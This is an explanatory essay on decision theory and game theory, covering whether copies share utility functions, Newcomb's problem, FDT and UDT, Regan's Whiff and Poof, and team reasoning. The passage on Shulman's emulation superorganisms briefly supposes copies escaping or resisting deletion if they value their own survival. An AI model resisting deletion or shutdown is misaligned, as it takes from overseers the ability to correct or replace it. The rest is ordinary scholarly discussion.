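# Cooperating with Copies and with Agents Who Share Your Utility Function, and the Role of Pre-commitment

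## What do sharing a utility function, being a copy and cooperating acausally mean?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Game theory studies choices whose results also depend on what other agents choose. Cooperation between copies involves both. Suppose two agents in separate rooms must each pick an option that affects them both. They cannot talk, watch each other, or reward or punish each other afterwards. If the other agent is a stranger, the first can only guess what it will choose. But suppose the other agent wants exactly what the first one wants, or reasons through exactly the same steps. Does either fact give the first agent a reason to cooperate that it would not have with a stranger?

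Philosophers began discussing like-minded reasoners in the late 1970s, as an offshoot of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction. Since 2009 much of the discussion has moved to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, and to researchers close to it. The two groups disagree about much but use mostly the same terms.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher the more the agent wants that outcome. Agents are rarely sure what an act will lead to, so they also need probabilities. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

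The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she spends a dull week studying, passing has utility 1 for her and failing has utility −8. If she has fun instead, passing has utility 5 and failing has utility −2. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not.

- Study: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
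- Don't study: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

So she should study.

Nothing here requires the student to be selfish. A utility function can give high numbers to outcomes in which other people do well, or in which a forest survives. Two agents share a utility function when they assign the same number to every state of the world, whoever benefits in it. Two trustees who want a hospital to have as much money as possible, and want nothing else, share one. Two people who each want to be rich do not, even though both would describe the wish in the same words, because a world in which only the first is rich ranks high for one and low for the other. (Preferences that need an "I" or a "me" to state them are called indexical, and they cause trouble for copies in particular.)

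### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard test case for cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, which comes from Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation, who ran the first experiment with it in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story. Police hold two accomplices separately, and a prosecutor offers each a deal for confessing. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". In the table below, the first number in each cell is the row player's utility and the second is the column player's.

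| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game is one-shot, so the players meet only once, and each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs can be any numbers that keep the order given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). A player does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone.

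In the table, if Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore strictly dominates cooperating for Row, meaning that it gives Row a higher payoff whatever Column does. Row needs to know only its own payoffs to see this, and Column can reason in the same way.

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which no player can gain by changing only its own move. Mutual defection is one, since a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. It is the only one, because a player can gain by defecting from any other outcome. If both cooperate, either can go from 3 to 5, and if only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1. So two players who follow dominance get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

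Dominance is a safe guide only when the columns of the table do not depend on the choice of row. For the student, having fun also dominates studying, since it is worth 5 rather than 1 if she is going to pass and −2 rather than −8 if she is going to fail. She would still be foolish to stay out all week, because studying raises her chance of passing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player's move does not depend on your own in the way that an exam result depends on study. Decision theorists disagree mainly about whether the other player's move can depend on yours in some other way that matters.

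### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle that exposed the disagreement, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. The night before, a predictor who is right 95% of the time forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all of this and wants as much money as possible.

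Four theories of rational choice give different accounts of what the agent should do and why. They differ on what else the agent should suppose is different when it imagines making another choice.

Under **causal decision theory (CDT)**, an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, the agent cannot change what is in the opaque box, so the probability *p* that it holds the million is the same for both acts. Taking only the opaque box is then worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so the agent takes both, whatever *p* is.

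Under **evidential decision theory (EDT)**, an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, treating the act itself as evidence about the world. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so that act is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000. Taking both is evidence that the million is not there, so that act is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. The agent therefore takes one box.

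Under **functional decision theory (FDT)**, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed this in *Functional Decision Theory*. In Newcomb's problem, they argue, a reliable predictor must have worked through an accurate model of the agent's procedure. An agent who imagines the procedure ending in "one box" should therefore also imagine that the predictor foresaw this and filled the box, so the agent takes one box.

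**Updateless decision theory (UDT)** holds that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything, where a policy is a complete plan for what to do given each possible observation. Wei Dai set out the idea in a 2009 LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, though the name came later. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box looked best beforehand, so the agent takes one box.

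EDT and UDT recommend the same choice in the standard Newcomb's problem, but they disagree when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. An evidential agent then takes both boxes, because its choice no longer gives it any evidence about what the box contains. An updateless agent still takes only the million, because that plan had the higher expected payoff before it looked.

FDT and UDT are closely related. One difference is how they work out what would follow if a decision procedure gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT uses a method modelled on causal reasoning. Dai's UDT, according to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, stays closer to the evidential method, which treats the choice as information.

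Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without settling it. Causal theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer, but compare them to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers, though not because they fly business class.

### Copies, influence and commitment

A copy of an agent is another agent that runs the same decision procedure with the same relevant information. Two agents with the same procedure may choose differently if only one of them learns something relevant to the choice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the clearest case, in which two identical deterministic agents play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each knowing that the other is identical. Neither agent's move causes the other's, but the moves must match because the same procedure with the same input gives the same output.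 The outcomes in the table where one agent gets 5 and the other gets 0 are therefore impossible. Causal decision theorists accept this and still think that each agent should defect.

A near-copy differs slightly from the agent in its procedure or its information, so its choice usually, but not always, matches the agent's. Soares and Fallenstein mention an opponent who makes the same move as the agent 90% of the time.

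Being a copy concerns how an agent decides, while sharing a utility function concerns what it wants. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Each of two identical programs may be designed to make money only for itself. The two hospital trustees want the same thing, but one may decide by spreadsheet and the other by instinct.

Leslie (1991) imagined a universe whose two halves contain perfect doubles. If he throws a stone at a bird in his half, his double cannot fail to throw one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" the other throw, and thought it "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done". This link is now more often called acausal influence, which means that one agent's choice is a guide to another's without causing it.

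"Influence" is a slightly misleading word, because nothing passes between the two agents. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who sees one show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure the other will show the same for that sum, though neither display affects the other. The term also leaves open whether, and why, such a link should matter to a choice. An evidential theorist sees one agent's choice as evidence about the other's, while a functional theorist sees one procedure whose single output appears in two places. A causal theorist accepts that the link is real but doesn't see it as a reason to act one way or the other, just as heads on one toss of a coin of unknown bias is evidence of heads on the next but does not cause it.

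Cooperating acausally means cooperating, because of such a link, with an agent one can neither affect nor observe. Acausal trade is a related but more ambitious idea. As LessWrong describes it, two agents who may have quite different goals each predict what the other wants and do it.

To pre-commit is to bind one's later choice in advance, so that it no longer depends on what seems best at the time. This is stronger than resolving to do something, since a resolution can be dropped. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz says that an agent who commits to taking one box turns its future self into an automaton, which executes the plan without making a decision. An agent that can commit before the predictor makes her forecast should do so, which Schwarz calls uncontroversial. Even a causal theorist agrees, because a commitment made that early causes the predictor to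 expect one-boxing and to put the million in the box. After the forecast, the commitment's only effect is to lose the agent a thousand dollars. The remaining dispute is over how an agent should choose if it never had the chance to commit, or didn't take it.

Contributors to LessWrong count rewriting one's code, signing a binding contract and putting up assets as security among the formal ways to pre-commit. Only the first fits the strict definition, because the other two leave the later choice open and change its payoffs. Suppose that both players in the prisoner's dilemma deposit 3 units, which they lose if they defect. Defection then yields 2 against a cooperator and −2 against a defector, while cooperation still yields 3 and 0. Cooperation now dominates, and no decision theorist would object to it, but the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

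### Two senses of "cooperate"

So far "cooperate" has mostly been the label of a move, the one that corresponds to the prisoner's silence. In ordinary speech it means something else, namely acting so that the shared or joint result is best. With the standard numbers it is easy to miss the difference. Read the entries in the table as sums of money, and suppose that both players care only about the total, whoever receives it. They now share a utility function, and the table becomes:

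| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

This is a common-payoff game, meaning that every player receives the same payoff in every outcome. "Cooperate" is now the dominant move, and it also leads to the best joint result.

But if the lone defector gets 7 instead of 5, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma for players who each want money for themselves, because the order of the payoffs has not changed. For players who care about the total, two cooperators produce 6, while one cooperator and one defector produce 7, so the best joint result requires one player to make the move labelled "defect". To avoid this, the reward for mutual cooperation must be at least the average of the lone defector's and the lone cooperator's payoffs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The standard payoffs meet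 this condition, with a reward of 3 against an average of 2.5. Many common-payoff games have no move that deserves the label "cooperate". For example, two people searching two valleys for a lost child cooperate by going to different valleys, so neither valley is in itself the cooperative choice.

The second sense is also less definite when the players' interests diverge. Agents who share a utility function agree on which outcome is best, but in a prisoner's dilemma each selfish player most wants to be the lone defector. Selfish players agree only that mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each, is better than mutual defection, which gives them 1 each. For them, cooperating means reaching an outcome that both prefer to mutual defection.

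I may have either of two reasons to cooperate with an agent I cannot communicate with or influence. The first is that it wants what I want. Its gains are then gains by my values too, so I have nothing to win by exploiting it, though I may still have to predict its choice so that we can coordinate. The second is that it will choose as I choose. That could hold even if neither of us cares about the other's welfare, but it is a reason to cooperate only if a choice I do not cause can properly bear on my own.

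## Does a copy of you share your utility function?

A perfect copy can want something different from the original as soon as it exists, before any new experience has changed it. The two have one reason to cooperate, because they reason in exactly the same way, but they may not have the second reason, which is wanting the same things.

### The same code with different goals

*Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions* (Skalse, 2018) gives a short argument for the claim in its title. Skalse defines an agent as optimising a utility function when it pushes its environment towards states to which that function assigns higher values. If two copies of an agent with the goal "gain resources" are in the same environment, each pushes towards states in which it holds the resources itself. By this definition, they optimise different utility functions even though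 their code is identical.

Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the resources that copies 1 and 2 hold. Copy 1 ranks states by *u*₁ = *r*₁ and copy 2 ranks them by *u*₂ = *r*₂. If copy 1 holds all 10 available units, the state is (10, 0), which copy 1 values at 10 and copy 2 values at 0.

Robert Miles, replying to Skalse, traced the difference to the words "me" and "I". The code amounts to "Maximise the resources that I have control over", which does not assign a value to any state of the world until someone specifies who "I" is. The result is *u*₁ or *u*₂, depending on whether "I" is copy 1 or copy 2. Another commenter, Vaniver, imagined two clones, Alice and Bob, who fight over dollars because each wants the money in their own wallet.

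The code need not contain any such word. Linda Linsefors gave the example of programs that learn to increase a reward signal, where each copy has its own physically separate signal. Chris van Merwijk suspected that almost all possible agents are like this, because one program run in two places always runs in two contexts. This argument fits agents that try to increase a reward signal better than an agent whose goal is to have as many forests in the world as possible.

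A programmer may not be able to solve the problem by replacing "I" with a name. Philosophers have long argued that "I" does something no name or description can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells the philosopher John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Even believing "John Perry is making a mess" might not have stopped him, since he could have forgotten that he was John Perry.

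Perry also described two hikers, one of whom is attacked by a bear. Both know which of them the bear has attacked, but the one under attack curls up into a ball and the other runs for help. Similarly, two copies with indexical preferences may agree about every fact, including that copy 1 is about to get the money, and still disagree about whether that is good news.

Suppose instead that the programmer replaces "my account" with "account 4471", the original program's account, and then copies the program. The original and the copy now share a utility function, because both try to fill account 4471, even though only the original owns it.

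### Which preferences copies have in common

Moral philosophers draw a similar line between agent-neutral and agent-relative aims. Derek Parfit, who introduced the terms, called a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives all agents common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims. Thomas Nagel had a formal test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains with two principles about a person *p*:

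- If an act will make someone happy, *p* has reason to promote it.
- If an act will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has reason to promote it.

A reason is agent-relative if the principle's condition mentions *p*, as in the friend principle, and agent-neutral if it doesn't, as in the other principle. By this test, egoism is agent-relative and a utilitarianism that counts everyone's welfare is agent-neutral.

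Copying an agent copies its principles. The two copies must rank outcomes in the same way if those principles never refer to the agent who holds them, but may disagree if they do. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) gives the example of two nationalists from different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong". They want different things, and their beliefs would no longer be identical if "my country" were replaced with each country's name. But two copies of one nationalist who both stay at home want the same country to win, and two copies of a mother may both care about the same children. Copies are less likely to agree when they care about "me" than about "my country" or "my children", because "me" refers to someone different for each copy.

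Armstrong needed these distinctions for the Sleeping Beauty problem. In one version, a coin toss decides whether an experimenter creates one agent (heads) or two identical agents in identical rooms (tails). Philosophers usually ask what probability an agent who wakes in such a room should assign to heads. Armstrong asked which bets the agent should accept, and found that the answer depends on how it values the other copy. He sorted agents as follows.

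| Kind of agent | What it wants | Do its copies share a utility function? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical | The success of some cause, such as more paperclips or higher shareholder value, whatever happens to the agent | Yes |
| Total utilitarian | The largest sum of everyone's wellbeing | Yes |
| Average utilitarian | The highest average wellbeing | Yes |
| Physically selfish | The wellbeing of one physically continuous individual, itself | No |
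| Psychologically selfish | Its own wellbeing, or that of an identical mind that exists in its place | No, though they agree about worlds with only one of them |

Two copies of a total utilitarian will always agree, as will two copies of an average utilitarian, even though a total and an average utilitarian can disagree. For example, if one world has one person at wellbeing 5 and another has two people at 4 each, the total utilitarian prefers the second (8 against 5) and the average utilitarian prefers the first (5 against 4). Copies don't need to be altruistic toward everyone to want the same thing in their dealings with each other. An agent may want a chocolate bar for itself rather than for Cinderella, yet not mind which of its copies eats it.

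Armstrong calls the possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White to separate the two kinds of selfishness. If the coin lands tails, both exist, and either kind of selfish Beauty cares only about herself. If it lands heads, only one exists, who could be either. A physically selfish Beauty assigns no value to a world containing only Snow White. A psychologically selfish Beauty values that world as much as one containing only herself, because Snow White has the same mind as her. The same holds for Snow White, so psychologically selfish copies disagree only about worlds that contain both of them.

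### Why selfishness may not last

Armstrong argues that even a selfish agent has to value some future version of itself, since otherwise it could hardly be said to make decisions. It therefore has to define which versions count, and different definitions lead to different choices. He concludes that selfishness "is not a stable concept", because agents who can change their definition of it will be motivated to do so.

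An example in the comments on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* involves an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist regards both copies as its future, so it wants the chooser to pick the 2 units. But if the chooser is still an egoist, it will take the 1 unit for itself. The original egoist therefore has a selfish reason to turn itself into some other kind of agent before it is copied.

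Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent. In the first, the agent's utility depends on its own perceptions, so each copy cares about its own perceptions. In the second, the designer writes a detailed description of the agent into a utility function that never changes, so all the copies have the same function. In the third, the agent starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. Its copies want the same thing until they see something different, such as the numbers on their doors.

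Only the agent with the fixed description is reflectively consistent, which means that it would not choose to rewrite itself if it could. Dai argues that humans cannot be agents of that kind from birth, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. One commenter thought that a brain could point to itself without such a description, just as a number in a computer's memory can give the position of data on that machine. If the number is moved to another machine, it points to different data. This would explain how people come to be selfish, but an agent with such a pointer still has the egoist's problem before it is copied.

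The commenter cousin_it used similar reasoning against Skalse, arguing that a very smart agent would rewrite itself at startup, before observing anything. Its new utility function would be a weighted sum of all its copies' selfish utilities, with each weight equal to the probability of turning out to be that copy. With two equally likely copies, the function is ½*r*₁ + ½*r*₂. Moving a unit of utility from one copy to the other doesn't change the function's value, while destroying a unit in a fight lowers it by ½ for both copies. If the agent had thought it 90% likely to be copy 1, both copies would share the function 0.9*r*₁ + 0.1*r*₂, which favors copy 1, so copy 2 would work mostly for copy 1.

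Skalse answered that any agents with different preferences have a reason to merge them if enforcing cooperation takes fewer resources than conflict, so the same argument would suggest that very intelligent agents with different utility functions are rare in general. For cousin_it, copies are a special case because they reason identically until they observe something, which leaves hardly any trade to arrange, but nobody knew how to formalise such a trade between agents with different code. Van Merwijk objected that an agent may not know that it has copies, or may be unable to change its code without first observing something. Two human sociopaths could not average their utility functions without major changes to their brains. The reply was that the argument concerned idealised agents that follow updateless decision theory, not humans.

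I think Skalse's claim still holds despite cousin_it's argument. Copies can start out with different utility functions, and the argument gives some of them a reason to replace those functions while they still can. The argument does not apply to a copy that has already found out which one it is, unless that copy still cares about how things seemed before it found out.

Another response is to deny that the copies have separate interests. *cooperation without kindness or strategy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an agent can identify with its clone so fully that the clone's outcomes count as its own, even if the clone defects. Such an agent faces no prisoner's dilemma with its clone, but Alice and Bob, who have separate wallets, do not identify with each other in this way.

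### Superorganisms and drifting values

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers what copies could do if they did have common goals. The copies are brain emulations, hypothetical programs that mimic particular human brains closely enough to do almost any human job. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

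Such a group could save an emulation at its most alert and productive, start a copy of it for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour or so. The group could also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape. In a competitive market, where copying drives wages down to the cost of running the hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else. A superorganism that lost 90% of its members in a war would be no worse off than after an ordinary day's deletions, provided it could replace them.

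Shulman does not think that copying alone produces this willingness to die. Some emulations might have it because they see a copy's survival as their own. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere, though the question was about a successor, not a sibling copied from the same original. Other emulations might be like a soldier who would die for her country, and would do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. An emulation A who cares only about its own future selves would still want its copies B and C to care equally about each other, because A cares equally about both. This is the same egoist's motive as before, but here psychological training would carry it out.

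Copies begin with the same motives and loyalties, but Shulman allows that different experiences might change them. His remedy is for copies to agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies from the same saved state, before their values have drifted far. This requires their values and their willingness to be deleted to last for one working period. The saved emulation must also have the right values to begin with. If it wanted above all to stay alive, its copies would have identical, stable motives, but each would resist deletion.

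The economist Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, replied that shared values are expensive to maintain. A mind's values may be hard to separate from the rest of it, and differences between copies' values may be costly to find and remove as they appear. If copies live only briefly, they cannot adapt to different jobs, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson accepted that copies trained for the same work would coordinate somewhat better, but thought that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains more cheaply. He also pointed out that agents with identical values can still coordinate poorly.

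I think Hanson's point about specialists is the strongest of these. Resetting copies keeps their values the same by erasing what they have learned since the last save. Copies that keep their separate experiences become more useful for different jobs, but it becomes harder to be sure they still want the same thing.

### Wanting the same thing and deciding the same way

A shared utility function rules out a prisoner's dilemma, whether or not the players are copies. In a prisoner's dilemma, the outcome where only one player defects is the best for the defector and the worst for the cooperator, which is impossible if both rank outcomes the same way. The twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays once against a copy and each cares only about its own payoff, is therefore possible only because copies can want different things.

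Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example of players who differ in both respects. He thought the story of the two prisoners misleads people because most of us cannot help caring a little about the other prisoner. So he replaced one player with a machine that values only paperclips, and the other with humanity, which needs a scarce substance to cure a fatal disease. If both cooperate, humanity saves 2 billion lives and the machine gains 2 paperclips. If both defect, humanity saves 1 billion lives and the machine gains 1 paperclip. If only one defects, it gets 3 billion lives or 3 paperclips, and the other side gets nothing.

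The table gives an example for each combination.

| | Same decision procedure | Different decision procedures |
|---|---|---|
| **Same utility function** | Two copies of a fundraising program play for one hospital, which receives 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. | A methodical and an impulsive searcher, who care only about finding a lost child, each choose one of two valleys. They succeed if they choose different ones. |
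| **Different utility functions** | Alice and Bob, who are clones, play a twin prisoner's dilemma for their own wallets. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. | Humanity and the paperclip machine play a prisoner's dilemma over the scarce substance. |

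## If two agents want the same outcome, what can still go wrong?

In some games, nothing can go wrong. When both players in the standard prisoner's dilemma value the total payout, cooperating raises that total from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other player defects. Even a causal decision theorist therefore cooperates, whatever it believes about the other player.

Agents who want the same outcome have little reason to deceive each other. If one lies, the other chooses with worse information, and both share any resulting loss. Selfish players can have a reason to deceive, as the game theorist Robert Aumann showed with a game called the Stag Hunt. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt a stag and 7 each if both chase hares. If they split up, the one chasing hares gets 8 and the one hunting the stag gets nothing. As Gold and Colman (2018) explain in *Team Reasoning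 and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, each hunter wants the other to hunt the stag whatever he plans to do himself. The other hunter therefore can't infer his plans from a promise to hunt the stag.

Now suppose both hunters care only about the total catch. Hunting the stag together is worth 18, chasing hares together 14, and splitting up 8. A hunter who means to chase hares now wants his partner to chase them too. He has no reason to say "stag" unless he means it, so his partner can believe him.

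These agents also lose nothing by giving up resources, so they can do it without the contract that selfish players would need. If one hospital trustee can invest the hospital's money better than the other, the second should hand over everything he controls and ask for nothing back, because he values only the hospital's balance.

Yet adding up the payoffs does not always make cooperation the dominant move. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, give a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 10, mutual cooperators get 8 each, mutual defectors get 6 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. If both players value the average of the two payoffs, the table becomes:

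| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

Even when both players want exactly the same outcome, each still has to guess what the other will do. In this game, an agent who expects the other to defect should also defect, since 6 is more than 5. Two defectors do better in total (12) than one defector and one cooperator (10), which is not true of the standard payoffs.

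### Whiff and Poof

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), the philosopher Donald Regan gives an example in which the only difficulty is guessing what the other agent will do. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button they can push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers measure how good the world is overall, and we can suppose that this is all either agent cares about.

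| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes. If Whiff alone had pushed, the total would have fallen from 6 to 0, so not pushing was his best choice given what Poof did. The same is true of Poof. Each made the best choice given what the other did, but together they got 6 when they could have had 10.

Regan aimed this example at act-utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. He took no view on which consequences are good, so the argument applies to any two agents who share a goal and each do their individual best. Both agents satisfy the theory if both push, but also if neither does, so Regan called the theory "indeterminate". It always permits the best joint result but does not guarantee it.

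In defense of act-utilitarianism, J. L. Mackie argued that rational players who know they are on the same side will act as if they had planned together. Regan agreed that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push, but pointed out that Mackie had not derived this from the act-utilitarian principle. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, then under that principle Whiff shouldn't push either.

In another defence, Whiff has no idea what Poof will do, so he might treat Poof's two options as equally likely. Pushing is then worth ½ × 10 = 5 and not pushing ½ × 6 = 3, so he pushes, and so does Poof. Regan replied that this works only by luck. He changed one number in the table, so that the total is 5 instead of 0 when Whiff alone pushes. At even odds, Whiff still prefers to push (7.5 against 3), but Poof prefers not to (5.5 against 5). They get 5, although they could still get 10 by both pushing.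 Regan also rejected the assumption that Poof will do whatever Whiff does, because nothing in the example links their choices.

Regan thought that even an agreement to push would not settle the matter, since each agent should keep it if the other keeps it and break it if the other breaks it. If both break it, each has again done the best he could given the other's choice. Regan even doubted that act-utilitarians could change each other's expectations by making an agreement.

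That last doubt seems too strong. Whiff should push if he thinks the probability *p* that Poof will push is above 3/8, because 10*p* is then greater than 6(1 − *p*). Two agents who understand each other's words and have no motive to mislead should be able to raise *p* above 3/8 by talking. But Regan is right that the theory does not guarantee success and that talking is often impractical. Voters, for example, cannot all meet beforehand to agree on what to do.

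### The dispute from Hodgson to Parfit

Gold and Sugden credit David Hodgson with first using a game like this, in 1967, though Max Khan Hayward's *Doing Our “Best”?* also lists a 1965 work by Allan Gibbard among the discussions of it. Hodgson was arguing about rule-utilitarianism, which tells people to follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. Many philosophers at the time thought rule-utilitarianism was equivalent to act-utilitarianism.

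In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden retells Hodgson's argument as a story about football. Player A must pass the ball left or right at the same moment as player B runs left or right to meet it. They have an 11% chance of scoring if both go right, a 10% chance if both go left, and no chance otherwise. The day before the match, their coach tells them both to go right. When A asks why, the coach says that this gives the team its best chance. A replies that going right is good only if B goes right too, and that B has been given no more reason to do so than he has. A rule-utilitarian coach can answer that going right is the best rule for both to follow, but a coach who can appeal only to each player's best reply to the other cannot answer A's objection.

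David Gauthier disagreed in 1975. He held that players can coordinate in such games without abandoning the ordinary principles of individual rational choice.

Rule-utilitarianism has the opposite weakness. If Poof is going to leave his button alone, a Whiff who pushes on principle turns 6 into 0. Regan wanted a theory that would work however many people followed it. He called a theory "adaptable" if the agents who satisfy it always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He offered a proof that no theory of the form "do the act which ..." can be adaptable, and so his own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, also requires a way of deciding:

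1. Identify the other agents who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences.
2. Do your part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it behaves.

If Poof is unwilling, Whiff leaves his button alone and saves the 6. If both are willing and recognise this, both push.

The problem is in the first step, because whether Poof is willing to cooperate with Whiff may depend on whether he thinks Whiff is willing, and Whiff is in the same position. The economist Roy Harrod had earlier suggested a similar idea, which the philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan argued over two difficult chapters that such an idea is neither, but admitted that his finished theory has a defect.

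Identifying partners can also take time. A reader of the blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010) imagined buttons that can be pushed only for a moment, too briefly for anyone to work out who else is willing to cooperate. Co-operative utilitarians would then never push, while act-utilitarians might. The post's author replied that these agents do not choose badly, because their way of deciding has removed the better option before they can choose it. The distinction is fair, but the agents still lose the 4 units.

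Derek Parfit came to think Regan's project misguided. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) suggested that one extra sentence could replace the second half of Regan's book: we act rightly if we produce the best outcome we could. On this view, if neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each acts rightly but the two together act wrongly. Parfit saw no contradiction in this, just as there is none in saying that people who are each weak may be strong together.

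Whiff can't work out what to do from the extra sentence alone. Parfit thought this didn't matter, because people must decide based on what they have reason to believe, and Whiff has good reason to believe that Poof will push. The best outcome is salient, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that stands out to everyone. Two egoists with the same interests could use salience just as well, so the players need no special moral theory.

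The salient outcome is not always the best one. In another of Parfit's examples, two rescuers who cannot communicate each choose between A, B and C. They save nine people if both choose A, ten if both choose B or both choose C, and nobody if they choose differently. Parfit thought that both should choose A, because it is the only option whose result no other option matches. If both instead pick at random between B and C, they make the same choice half the time and save five people on average.

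Parfit's reply is convincing for people who can count on seeing a problem the same way. He admitted that it fails if nothing stands out, or if different things stand out to different people. Margaret Gilbert also objected, and Gold and Colman agree, that even when a pair of choices stands out, that does not by itself give either player a reason to do their part in it.

### Reasoning as a team

Economists usually discuss this problem using a game that Michael Bacharach named Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. Whiff and Poof are playing a version of it.

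Standard game theory does not recommend High, even though it seems the only sensible choice. A player has a reason to choose High only if she expects the other player to choose it, and the other player is in the same position. The same is true of Low. Gold and Colman also reject the argument from even odds. If it were sound, the other player would follow it too and be certain to choose High, which contradicts the assumption of even odds. Hayward thinks a player can avoid the contradiction by assuming that the other acts at random and thinking no further. But the player would then be assuming that she reasons and the other player does not.

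Caring more about the other player does not help either. In Colman, Pulford and Rose's *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (2008), a player gives 60% of the weight to her own payoff and 40% to the other's. Mutual High is then worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2, as before, and no other payoff changes. The players' payoffs are equal in every outcome, so no such weighting changes them.

In theories of team reasoning, the payoffs stay the same, but each player asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what you will probably do?" She looks for the combination of choices that is best for the group and, if there is only one, does her part in it. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both players to choose High, so she chooses High.

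According to Gold and Sugden, this reasoning requires each player to identify with the group, which means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective. Each must want to maximize the same payoff function, and there must be only one combination of choices that does so. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each player can then conclude "I should choose High" without first predicting the other's choice.

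Players may not know whether the other is reasoning in this way. In Bacharach's theory, each player identifies with the group with probability ω and otherwise reasons as an individual. Take Gold and Sugden's dilemma with the averaged payoffs 8, 5 and 6, in which individual reasoners defect. If team reasoners cooperate, the expected value for the group is

8ω² + 10ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 2ω + 4ω².

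This is more than 6, the value if everyone defects, only when ω is greater than ½. So a team reasoner should cooperate in this game only if she thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a team reasoner too.

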